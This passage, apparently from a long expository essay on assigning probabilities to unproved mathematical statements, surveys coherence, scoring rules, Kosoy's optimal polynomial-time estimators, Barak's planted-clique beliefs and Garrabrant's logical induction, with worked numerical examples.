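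The guarantee depends on having random data whose pattern reveals the answer. Sampling provides such data for π, but no one knows how to get it for Goldbach's conjecture, where checking more even numbers could turn up a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists. The theorem also applies only in the long run, so it does not limit how incoherent the person will be after a given amount of computing.

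### Whether it helps to be nearly coherent

In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek describes a common defense of coherence, which is that incoherent credences are needlessly bad at some job, such as guiding action or estimating truth values accurately. If that is the reason to be coherent, we would expect a nearly coherent person to do the job nearly as well as a fully coherent one. The philosopher Julia Staffel developed this idea in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), where she argues that people who cannot be fully coherent still benefit from becoming more coherent, provided they do so in the right way.

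The Goldbach example shows why the proviso matters. Changing the probabilities of the conjecture and its negation from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55 moves them straight towards the nearest coherent pair, and it lowers the total Brier score from 0.52 to 0.505 whether the conjecture is true or false. Changing them to 0.6 and 0.45 instead reduces the incoherence more, because the sum is closer to 1, but the score improves to 0.36 only if the conjecture is true and worsens to 0.66 if it is false.

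Staffel's approach works best when the reasoner knows how the statements are related and can calculate the nearest coherent credences. Hacking and Pettigrew use these same known relations to decide which worlds a person has ruled out. But if coherence requires conforming to all of logic, the only coherent credence in Goldbach's conjecture is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so a person who has a credence of 60% and has not settled the conjecture does not know whether to raise or lower it.

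## Scoring a method over many problems instead of one statement

Someone can coherently give 91% to a remote digit of π being 7, and will score very well if it is 7. Doing this for a thousand remote digits would probably score badly, since only about a tenth of the digits computed so far are 7s. At that rate, always giving 91% to 7 would result in an average Brier score of 0.75, while always giving it 10% would result in 0.09. Researchers in computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, build on this observation by scoring the procedure that produces the probabilities instead of any single probability.

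### Why the average, and not the worst case

MacFie starts from a class of yes-or-no questions, such as "is n prime?" for every whole number n. A plausibility function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each question in the class, and MacFie compares only functions that stay within a limit on computing time. The class needs more than one question because, for any single question, either a program that always prints 1 or one that always prints 0 is perfect, and both take almost no time.

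Worst-case performance, which complexity theorists often use to judge algorithms, is useless for comparing methods of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A function that assigns 50% to everything has a Brier score of 0.25 on every statement. To have a better worst score, a function would have to give more than 50% to every true statement and less than 50% to every false one, and anyone could then solve the whole problem by rounding its outputs to 0 or 1. So unless an exact solution fits within the time limit, no function beats a constant 50% by this measure, and a person who knows a great deal about prime numbers counts as no better than a person who knows nothing.

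MacFie instead assumes a probability distribution over the questions, reflecting those that come up in practice, and uses the expected score. Partial knowledge then helps, since a function can gain on most questions even if it does badly on a few. The random choice of question also supplies the element of chance that was missing for a single digit of π, even though the answer to each question is fixed.

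### Is a random 100-digit number prime?

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives an everyday example. A car passes with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend who is only guessing offers you ten to one that the number is composite. You can't factor it in your head, but you know that about 1 in ln N of the integers near N are prime, which here is about 6%. You can also see that the number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Those checks rule out many composite numbers but no large primes, so you multiply 6% by 2, 3/2 and 5/4 to get a probability of about 22% that the number is prime. You accept the bet because it wins 10 or loses 1, for an expected gain of about 1.4.

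You lose, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099. It was still a good bet, in the sense that someone who takes such bets on random plates that pass the same checks will make money.

A random integer near 10^100 has about a 1 in 230.3 chance of being prime, or 0.43%. One method assigns every integer a 0.43% probability of being prime. A slower method first tries dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and assigns 0 if any of them divides the number. This leaves 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 = 22.9% of the integers, including all the primes, so the method assigns each remaining integer 0.43%/0.229 = 1.9%. The table adds a method that divides by all 25 primes below 100 and one that assigns 0 to everything.

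| Method | Probability assigned | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0.00434 | infinite |
| Base rate | 0.43% | 0.00432 | 0.0280 |
| Divide by 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 0 or 1.9% | 0.00426 | 0.0215 |
| Divide by the primes below 100 | 0 or 3.6% | 0.00419 | 0.0187 |

The base-rate method and both division methods are calibrated, and they differ only in discrimination. Dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 lowers the expected Brier score by about 1.5% and the expected log score by about 23%. When the number is prime, raising its probability from 0.43% to 1.9% reduces the Brier penalty only from 0.99 to 0.96, since both probabilities are far from 1. The log penalty falls from 5.44 to 3.96, because the size of the drop depends on the ratio between the probabilities, and the new one is more than four times the old.

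These percentages could be misleading because the two scores have different units. A fairer comparison is how many integers a contest would need to show that division helps. The average advantage would reach twice its standard error with roughly 3,600 integers under the Brier score and 900 under the log score.

When true statements are rare, the log score separates good methods from mediocre ones sooner. The Brier score of the method that assigns 0 to everything is within half a percent of the base-rate method's, even though assigning 0 to everything is useless for finding primes. The log score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0 to a true statement, so it suits contests in which the entrants assign 0 only to statements they have refuted, as the division methods do. Kosoy's theory uses the Brier score, and Kosoy acknowledges that an optimal method may then assign 0 to a true statement.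 A logarithmic error might prevent this, but it creates other difficulties that Kosoy leaves aside.

### The best estimate for a given amount of computing

A computer can test a 100-digit number for primality in well under a second, so with that budget the best method is exact and scores 0. Kosoy defines what it means to be best when no exact method is available. Let k measure the size of a question, for instance its number of digits. Draw a question x of size k at random, and let f(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A procedure P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every rival procedure Q,

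E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k).

Both procedures must run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. The allowance ε(k) must shrink as k grows, and in the strictest version it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other such power. Some allowance is necessary because a rival can always store the answers to a finite number of questions. Primality falls outside the definition because it has an exact polynomial-time test. Kosoy suggests that a tighter limit on computation would let the definition cover it.

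For some questions the optimal estimate is 50%. Suppose that g is a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but that no efficient program can invert. We choose two random strings of bits, x and y, and publish y and g(x). The published strings determine whether the number of positions where x and y both have a 1 is odd, but Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that no efficient program can guess the answer noticeably more often than a coin toss would. Kosoy shows that a constant 50% is then an optimal estimator. Unlike on a list of statements paired with their negations, a constant 50% is not a sign of ignorance here, because nobody with limited time can do better.

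The errors of an optimal estimator have a property, orthogonality, that generalizes calibration. Let S be any efficient program that reads the question and the estimated probability and returns a number between −1 and 1. Let c be the average of (P − f)S. If c is far from zero, S has found a pattern in the errors, and we can exploit it by replacing P with P − cS:

E[(P − cS − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] − 2c² + c²E[S²].

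Since S² is at most 1, the replacement lowers the expected error by at least c². But P − cS is also efficient (provided it may store a few bits that depend on k), so it cannot beat P by more than ε. Therefore c² is at most ε, and no efficient program can find a large pattern.

To get calibration, let S be 1 when the estimated probability lies in a certain range and 0 otherwise. If P assigns probabilities between 70% and 80% to a share α of the questions, Kosoy's theorem implies that the fraction of them that are true lies within √(ε/α) of that range. If ε is 0.0001 and α is 4%, the margin is 5 percentage points.

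Orthogonality is stricter than calibration, because S may also use the question. The base-rate method for primes is calibrated, but it fails when S checks for even numbers, since it gives them a probability of 0.43% and none of them is prime. Checking for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7 fixes this error but leaves a similar one for multiples of 11. Machine-learning researchers later developed a similar requirement called multicalibration. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), a program sees a case, its predicted probability and an outcome, and tries to tell whether the outcome is real or came from a coin weighted by the prediction. The calibration errors within the groups of cases the program can pick out limit how well it can do this.

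Much of coherence also follows from a good average score. If two statements can never both be true, adding their optimal estimators gives an optimal estimator for "one or the other" under Kosoy's orthogonality condition. Two optimal estimators for the same questions must nearly agree on average, because otherwise the midpoint between them would have a lower expected squared error than either.

### When an optimal estimator exists

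Proving that a particular procedure is optimal means showing that no other efficient procedure does better, which is usually very hard. Kosoy instead proves two general existence theorems, using a weaker condition on ε that averages over different time limits.

In one theorem, the procedure is given an advice string, a short text that may depend on the size of the question and the time limit but not on the question itself. Every class of questions then has an optimal estimator, for the rather trivial reason that the advice can be the best short program. There may be no way to compute that program.

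The other theorem needs no such advice if someone can efficiently generate random questions together with their answers. This is easy for the question about x and y, because whoever chooses the strings can work out the answer before publishing them. The estimator generates a sample of solved questions, runs every program up to a certain length on them, and applies the program with the lowest average squared error to the new question. This is a form of learning from worked examples, but it is impractical. With a limit of a million steps per run, Kosoy's construction considers only programs of at most 19 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text. There are about a million of these, and running each on 130,321 examples could take 10^17 steps.

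Without advice, some classes have no optimal estimator. Suppose that every question of size k has the same answer. At each size, as with a single statement, either the program that always outputs 1 or the program that always outputs 0 is perfect, and both are fast. An optimal estimator must do nearly as well as both, so it must be nearly perfect at every size. If no efficient program is that good, no optimal estimator exists.

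### Beliefs about a hidden clique

In a 2016 blog post, *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak asks what an observer with limited computing power should believe about a hidden object. In his example, each pair of n points is joined with probability 1/2, and then k of the points are chosen at random and all joined to one another to form a clique. If k is large enough, the graph almost certainly determines which points are in the clique, but finding them may be hard. Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016) note in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* that the best polynomial-time methods work only when k is at least some constant multiple of √n.

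Suppose a graph has 10,000 points and the clique contains 91 of them. Before looking at the graph, an observer would give point 17 a 0.91% probability of being in the clique. A point outside the clique has about 5,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 50. A point inside has about 45 more, because it is joined to all 90 other members instead of about half of them. If point 17 has 5,100 neighbours, that count is about four times as likely for a member as for a non-member, and Bayes's rule raises the probability to 3.6%. An observer with more time could also count triangles and then larger patterns.

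Barak and colleagues require the estimates to be calibrated, so that their average over many random graphs equals the true average. This alone is a weak requirement, because assigning 0.91% to every point satisfies it. They therefore require calibration for every low-degree polynomial in the graph's connections and the clique's membership, such as the membership of point 17 multiplied by its number of neighbours. This resembles Kosoy's orthogonality with a narrower set of tests. The stronger requirement essentially determines the estimates, so nobody has to work out each update by hand.

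The "unicorns" of Barak's title appear when the graph has no planted clique. Among 10,000 randomly joined points, the largest clique will almost certainly have fewer than 30 members. An observer who can only count neighbours can't tell that the 91-point clique is missing, and still gives point 17 a 3.6% chance of belonging to it. Barak compares this to estimating the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. Mathematicians do something similar when they reason about the smallest counterexample to a conjecture that may well be true.

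Barak and colleagues prove that such beliefs can be very consistent. Their theorem concerns sum-of-squares, a powerful family of algorithms that can find more consequences the longer they run. For cliques somewhat smaller than √n, a random graph has estimates that pass all the consistency checks of the polynomial-time versions, although the clique does not exist. Those versions therefore cannot certify that it is absent. *Machinery for Proving Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds on Certification Problems* (2020) starts from the same recipe for other problems. The theorem doesn't rule out a better algorithm of another kind, and Barak wrote that a fuller theory of such probabilities had yet to be discovered.

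### Which class does a conjecture belong to?

A famous conjecture does not come with a distribution, as random integers and random graphs do. At the start of 2026, the Riemann hypothesis belonged to at least three classes: conjectures that most number theorists believed, general statements that had survived enormous numerical checks, and problems that had been open for over a century. The reference-class problem is that the fraction of true statements may differ among these classes, and we cannot tell from the hypothesis itself which class to use.

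A larger class of questions does not remove the difficulty. *What's the probability of the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2017) explains that if the hypothesis is one of infinitely many questions, getting it wrong does not affect a measure of long-run performance. MacFie adds that a procedure can always have the answer to one particular question built in, even when the class is a standard one.

The objection matters for what mathematicians could publish. In 1993 Doron Zeilberger imagined an abstract from around 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is "true with probability larger than 0.99999". MacFie suggests that such a result may be useful only if these probabilities are objective in some cases, and finds several ways they depend on the analyst, including the choice of class.

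The reply to Frege's objection applies here too, since people use the same heuristics on many problems. A mathematician who trusts a pattern after checking a million cases will probably do the same for many conjectures, and we can find out how often that trust is justified.

A result by Kosoy partly supports this reply. An optimal estimator for a broad class is also nearly optimal for any part of it that an efficient program can recognize, but the allowance grows from ε to ε/α if the part makes up a share α of the whole. Two people who prefer different classes can therefore use the same estimator if both classes are sizable parts of a broader one. The guarantee weakens as the part gets smaller, and it doesn't extend to a single conjecture. If ε is 0.00001, the allowance is 0.01 for a class that makes up a thousandth of the whole. For a class that makes up a hundred-thousandth, the allowance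 is 1, which guarantees nothing.

Real methods are also far from optimal, and the class of problems matters more for them. Checking divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives calibrated probabilities that random integers near 10^100 are prime. Among those integers, the ones with no prime factor below 100 each get a probability of 1.9%, but 3.6% of them are prime. A mathematician's rules of thumb could likewise be calibrated for routine lemmas and badly miscalibrated for conjectures that have resisted proof for decades. The reply therefore justifies scoring mathematicians on their records, but not applying a record to a different kind of statement without further evidence.

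An experiment could show how much the choice of class matters. Researchers would fix several classes in advance, for example lemmas from unpublished papers, conjectured identities and open problems from specialist lists. They would collect probabilities from the same people or programs before anyone settled the statements, then compare average scores and calibration within each class. If the same reasoners did best in every class, and their errors had the same direction and size, it would be reasonable to extend their records to a conjecture that fits several classes. If the ranking changed from class to class, a probability for such a conjecture would mean little until its author said which class they had based it on.

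## Requiring that no efficient bettor can profit

Scoring a method over a class of problems requires someone to choose the class. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, replaces that choice with a betting market. A reasoner's credences become prices at which anyone may buy or sell, and they count as good if no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. If the prices are systematically wrong on any class of statements that an efficient program can pick out, some strategy may be able to profit from the error.

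### The Benford test

Logical induction grew out of a narrower problem. In *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scott Garrabrant writes that researchers often change the question by assuming logical omniscience and assigning probabilities only to sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. He wanted probabilities for sentences that a long enough computation would settle, and began with a case in which the reasonable answer is clear.

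Garrabrant's series of posts *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* sets out the case using the Ackermann numbers, which grow extraordinarily fast. The first is 1, the second is 4, and the third is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below it. Nobody can compute the first digit of a late Ackermann number, but the first digits of many sequences, including the powers of 3, follow Benford's law. Under this law, a fraction log₁₀(1 + 1/d) of the numbers begin with the digit d, which is about 30.1% for the digit 1. A reasoner with no time to do better should therefore assign a probability of about 30.1% to "the n-th Ackermann number begins with 1". There are exceptions, such as the tenth Ackermann number, which is a power of 10 and so certainly begins with 1. A later post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* changes the sequence so that about 30.1% is a reasonable answer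 for every term.

The test is whether a general algorithm, given no information about Benford's law, arrives at this number. One attempt followed Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which predicts from all programs that might have produced the data and gives simpler ones more weight. It failed, which the post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes as surprising. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that passes. If the truth values in a simple sequence of sentences look like tosses of a coin with bias p, the algorithm's probabilities for those sentences converge to p.

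An algorithm can pass the test and still assign inconsistent probabilities to related sentences, a problem other researchers had treated separately. The test also leaves out sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. *Benford Test with Gaps* mixes such sentences into the sequence. No known algorithm passed that version at the time, and a similar but stronger requirement turned out to be impossible to meet.

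### Prices, theorems and traders

A logical inductor revises its credences in steps called days. On each day it assigns a price between 0 and 1 to every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. If the price of a sentence is 0.70, anyone may buy or sell a share in it for 70 cents. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a deductive process adds theorems to a list. For example, by day n it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

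A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares. Each day it may use all prices up to and including that day's, and it must compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. The number of shares it orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a trader cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price passes 50 cents.

On most days, most sentences have been neither proved nor disproved, so a trader's holdings have no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every plausible world. A plausible world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that agrees with the theorems listed so far and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, the value of its cash and shares never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time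 trader exploits it.

Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" and a share in some conjecture always cost 50 cents each on the market. Each day, one trader buys a share in the first sentence and another buys a share in the second. The deductive process proves that 1 + 1 = 2 on day 10 and never settles the conjecture.

| After day | "1 + 1 = 2": lowest value | "1 + 1 = 2": highest value | Conjecture: lowest value | Conjecture: highest value |
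|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −$4.50 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | $5 | $5 | −$5 | $5 |
| 100 | $50 | $50 | −$50 | $50 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $500 | −$500 | $500 |

The trader in "1 + 1 = 2" exploits the market because it never risks more than $4.50 and its gains have no limit. The trader in the conjecture does not exploit the market, even if the conjecture is true, because its possible losses also grow without limit. If it stopped after ten shares, it could gain or lose at most $5.

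A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two sentences that the axioms cannot prove individually, although they prove that at least one is true. If shares in the two sentences cost 20 and 30 cents, ten of each cost $5. Once the process has proved that at least one of the sentences is true, those twenty shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. A trader who can keep buying at those prices exploits the market.

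This standard is weaker than de Finetti's, under which the Bookie fails the standard if it can be made to take a single sure loss, and the Gambler may know any mathematical fact. A logical inductor can lose money to a trader that knows a particular digit of π, as long as the trader's profits eventually stop growing.

### How to build a market that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a market exists by giving an algorithm for its prices. It has four steps.

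The algorithm first lists the traders. No general method can determine whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every time limit and stops the program when its time runs out. If the program has not produced valid orders by then, it makes no trade that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears in this list, and the trader in position k may start trading on day k.

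Next, the algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could push its losses beyond its budget in some plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has limited possible losses, so a copy with a large enough budget makes the same trades and exploits the market too.

The third step combines the copies into one large trader, the trading firm. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gets the weight 2^(−k−b), so trader 3 with a budget of $2 trades at 1/32 of its normal size. With these weights, the firm can never lose more than $2 in total. If any copy's gains grow without limit, so do the firm's, because the firm receives a fixed fraction of those gains.

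In the last step, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm cannot profit. Suppose each price is raised by the number of shares the firm would buy at that price, or lowered by the number it would sell, but kept between 0 and 1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm trades a sentence only by buying at $1 or selling at $0, and neither trade can earn anything. The algorithm approximates these prices closely enough that the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Those gains total at most $1 over all days, so the firm does not exploit the market, and therefore no polynomial-time trader does.

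The continuity rule matters most when sentences refer to the market itself, as in "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would balance their orders. With continuous orders, a balancing price exists, and in a sequence of such sentences, one for each n, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 50 cents as n grows.

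The algorithm is computable but does not run in polynomial time, so the standard compares a reasoner with bettors who have much less computing power.

### What happens in the limit

The theorems about logical inductors follow from the criterion alone, so they hold for any market that meets it. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit a market lacking the property being proved.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high. That would earn at least 20 cents per cycle, and the trader would never hold more than one share.

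The limiting prices are also coherent. Every theorem has a limiting price of 1, every refutable sentence has a limiting price of 0, and the limiting prices of the remaining sentences obey the laws of probability. A reasoner therefore approaches logical omniscience by thinking for longer. Assigning 1 to every theorem in the limit is not much of an achievement by itself, because a program that prices every sentence at 0 until it finds a proof, and at 1 afterwards, does the same.

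If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price instead fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25 cents, another for less than 12.5 cents and so on, collecting any number of shares for less than $1 in all. The sentence is true in some plausible worlds, where these shares would be worth an unlimited amount.

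Because of this result, the limiting price need not match the truth. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms cannot prove it, its price stays below some number less than 1, however many even numbers the deductive process checks. Gaifman had proposed that a reasoner's credence in a general claim should approach certainty as the reasoner verifies more and more of its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can both meet that requirement and be coherent in the limit.

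### Patterns that appear before the proofs

The more distinctive results concern sequences of sentences. If a program can write out a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, then the price of the n-th theorem on day n converges to 1 as n grows, no matter how long the proofs are.

A slow computer program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though the axioms cannot prove this in general. They can prove it for any particular input, since running the program is a proof. Let the n-th sentence say that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. That run might take 2^n days, so the deductive process would not confirm the fiftieth sentence for about a quadrillion days. For large enough n, a logical inductor will price the n-th sentence close to $1 by day n. If it kept charging less than 95 cents for the n-th sentence on day n, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof and then buy a share in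 a later sentence. The trader would earn at least 5 cents each time and never have more than 95 cents at risk.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's relationship with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had good reason to trust later ones that he could not yet prove.

Prices also come to reflect logical relations between undecided sentences. For each input, exactly one of the sentences "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true. Once n is large enough, the three prices for input n on day n add up to nearly $1, even if nothing yet indicates which output is correct. If the sum kept exceeding $1.05, a trader could repeatedly sell one share of each and gain more than 5 cents each time, whatever the output was.

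Another theorem shows that, for any sequence of sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time, the market's price on day n comes to match its day-n expectation of the price at a given later date. A reasoner who meets the criterion therefore does not keep calling a statement 60% likely while expecting to call it 80% likely next month. The theorem holds even when the axioms neither prove nor disprove the sentences.

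### Sequences that look random

A theorem about pseudorandom sequences gives the answer to the Benford test. As before, a program must be able to write out the sentences in polynomial time, and now the axioms must also prove or disprove each one. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of the sentences is true in the long run, both in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can select. The rule may use the market's prices. The price of the n-th sentence on day n then converges to p.

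To see why, suppose p is 10% but the price is below 8 cents infinitely often. A trader that bought only on those days would gain at least 2 cents per share on average, because by assumption about 10% of its shares pay $1. It could limit its risk by waiting for earlier sentences to be settled before buying more shares.

Savage's bettor on the digits of π can therefore defend odds of nine to one, at least in the long run. For digits so remote that no efficient method can predict them, the price of "this digit is a 7" converges to 10 cents. This assumes that π has such digits, which nobody has proved. As Yuan notes, mathematicians do not even know whether π is normal, which requires among other things that all ten digits occur equally often in the long run.

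In some sequences of sentences, the truth values look unpredictable but the fraction that are true never converges. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a block have the same truth value, which depends on whether some very remote digit of π is even. Someone who cannot predict those digits should give each sentence 50%. Yet if the first three blocks are false and the fourth is true, 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, or 90%. If the fifth block is false, the figure drops to 9%. The 50% forecasts would almost always look very poor in a calibration check, even though 50% was reasonable for every sentence.

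A stronger version of the theorem covers this case. Roughly, it requires the frequency to be stable only in selections spread out enough that each chosen sentence is settled before the next one comes. Such a selection takes only a limited number of sentences from any one block, so the block sizes no longer matter, and the prices converge to 50 cents.

### Calibration depends on feedback

Because of examples like these blocks, Garrabrant and colleagues could not prove that a logical inductor is simply well calibrated. Their calibration theorem again covers sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time and that the axioms prove or disprove. Suppose infinitely many of these sentences were priced between, say, 70 and 80 cents on the relevant day. If the fraction of them that is true converges, its limit is between 70% and 80%. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still returns to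 that range, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often, but it may be far away in between.

A more general theorem concerns bias, the average difference between price and truth. If an efficient rule, which may use the market's prices, selects infinitely many of the sentences or gives them different weights, the bias over the selection comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to zero. This resembles Kosoy's orthogonality condition, under which no efficient program can find a large pattern in the errors of an optimal estimator. But Kosoy's condition limits the average error for each size of question, whereas a logical inductor's bias may be large for long periods.

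The bias is guaranteed to converge to zero only if the market gets feedback, meaning that the selected sentences are far enough apart for an efficient program to work out whether each is true before the market has to price the next. Daily rain forecasts meet this condition, and a series of routine lemmas that a theorem prover checks overnight might too. The theorem that comes closest to ordinary calibration does not cover a series of famous conjectures, the statements for which people most want probabilities, because a mathematician may have to judge dozens of them before learning whether the first was true.

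### Profits compared with scores

A scoring rule can rank two reasoners by scoring their probabilities on any finite list of settled statements. Exploitability only sorts reasoners into those who pass and those who fail, based on an infinite record.

A logical inductor provably remains one after any change to its prices on a finite number of days. Assigning 10% rather than 91% to each of a thousand claims that a remote digit is a 7 would probably give a far better average Brier score. But a logical inductor can begin with either set of prices, so the criterion does not favor one over the other. Conversely, a reasoner with an excellent record up to today would fail the criterion if it priced everything at zero from tomorrow onwards.

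Profits and scores are nevertheless closely related. Let x be the market's price for a sentence, r a rival's probability and v the truth value. Suppose a trader buys r − x shares, or sells them if the number is negative. Its profit is (r − x)(v − x), and a little algebra gives

profit = ½[(x − v)² − (r − v)²] + ½(r − x)².

The first bracket is how much lower the rival's Brier score is than the market's. Suppose the market's probability is 60%, the rival's is 80%, and the sentence is true. The market's Brier score is then 0.16 and the rival's is 0.04. The formula gives a profit of 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, which matches the 8 cents the trader earns by buying a fifth of a share at 60 cents per share and receiving $1 per share.

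The last term is never negative, so whenever a rival beats the market on total Brier score, a trader earns at least half the difference. Suppose the deductive process settles every sentence within a fixed number of days and the rival's probabilities can be computed in polynomial time. Then the rival's total lead over a logical inductor cannot grow without limit while staying above some fixed level, because the trader would exploit the market. The criterion gives no bound on how large the lead may become before it stops growing.

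### How long the long run is

The limit on that lead can be enormous. In the published construction, the trading firm gains less than $1 in total, and its other copies together lose at most $2. The weighted profit of any one copy is therefore less than $3, so trader k with a budget of b dollars can earn almost 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. If traders are listed in order of length, a 20-bit program is about the millionth. The market may not include it for a million days. After that, the guarantee allows a copy with a budget of $1 to win a sum with more than 300,000 digits.

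Computing the prices is also impractical, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal". The algorithm tries combinations of prices one by one. For 20 sentences priced to the nearest cent, there are about 10^40 combinations, and the algorithm has to check each one against up to a million ways of marking the sentences true or false.

Even with a faster algorithm, no computable rule could bound how long every theorem's price takes to approach $1. Suppose a rule named, for every theorem and every level below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. One could then decide whether any sentence was a theorem by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day on which the price was lower than the rule allowed for a theorem. A sentence that is not a theorem has a limiting price below $1, so the second search would eventually succeed.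 No program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no such rule exists for any logical inductor. This argument rules out only a single rule for all sentences, and useful limits may or may not exist for narrower families.

Garrabrant and colleagues reply that they did not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare the inductors to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out, but which rewards accurate experts and penalizes complicated ones, an idea common in machine learning. The analogy is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not help anyone judge whether a particular forecaster's probabilities are any good this year.

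### What the criterion offers for one conjecture

For a single sentence, the theorems guarantee only that its price will converge to a limit consistent with the limits for other sentences. The price of a provable conjecture could stay at 3% for a billion years without violating the criterion.

"Logical Induction" defends this approach on the grounds that a sentence belongs to many sequences at once. For instance, the claim that a program outputs 17 when given 32 belongs both to the sequence of claims that it outputs 17 on various inputs and to the sequence of claims about its output on 32. Traders who follow either pattern influence the price. This is an attractive response to the reference-class problem, because nobody has to choose the right class in advance, and traders who rely on misleading classes lose money. But it doesn't guarantee that the right traders will have gained enough influence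 by the time anyone needs the price.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that one also cannot tell the algorithm to concentrate on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and that it doesn't consider whether further thought is worth the effort, which Savage had wanted taken into account. In a comment on Yuan's article, Corfield objected that this approach leaves out one of the most interesting parts of the subject, which is what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. He had in mind analogies between different areas of mathematics, which experts often notice before any theory explains them.

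Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, answered that a logical inductor does detect some analogies. If two sequences of hard sentences usually have matching truth values, their prices will come to match, except where a difference makes them more accurate. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies consist of two lists that correspond item by item. Benson-Tilsen agreed but added that if a polynomial-time program could imitate the procedure behind mathematicians' creative leaps, a trader could use it too, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' judgements.

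That is probably right about the limit, but a program that imitated a mathematician would be very long. Even if it were only a megabyte (eight million bits), it would be at roughly position 2^8,000,000 in a list ordered by length, and it could not trade in the published algorithm until about day 2^8,000,000.

An accurate price may still be hard to learn from. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that the way a logical inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. A mathematician who sees the price of a conjecture rise from 60 to 70 cents would not know which argument caused the rise.

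### Finite versions

The criterion does not depend on defining efficiency as polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a practical experiment with a limited subject area, a collection of very fast traders and a standard numerical method for finding approximately stable prices. They leave open whether such a system would learn logical patterns well.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents the original criterion as one way to handle uncertainty about unproved statements. Its example is programs that play games against each other and can read each other's code. Some of these programs cooperate only if they find a proof of a required statement within a fixed budget, so a proof slightly over the budget does not lead them to cooperate. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the sentence "the opponent cooperates" and revise it as the search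 for a proof continued.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies the idea at a finite scale by proposing a limited form of de Finetti's betting test as a training objective for language models. As in logical induction, credences need only withstand bettors with limited computing power. The paper also describes a 2026 proposal by Andrews to measure incoherence by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best choice under linear constraints. Andrews's measure doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could apply it to unsettled statements.

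Both approaches move from an infinite record towards something a researcher can compute, but a measure that doesn't use correct answers loses an important part of the original standard. A model that assigns 50% to every statement and 50% to its negation offers no sure profit to a bettor who knows only that one of the two must be true. A logical inductor could not keep these probabilities as its prices forever, because a trader could profit by buying shares in easy theorems at 50 cents and waiting for the proofs.

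## Probabilities as summaries of heuristic evidence

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a conjecture long before anyone can prove it. Under the fourth standard, a good credence reflects the proper weight of each of those reasons.

### Pólya's patterns of plausible inference

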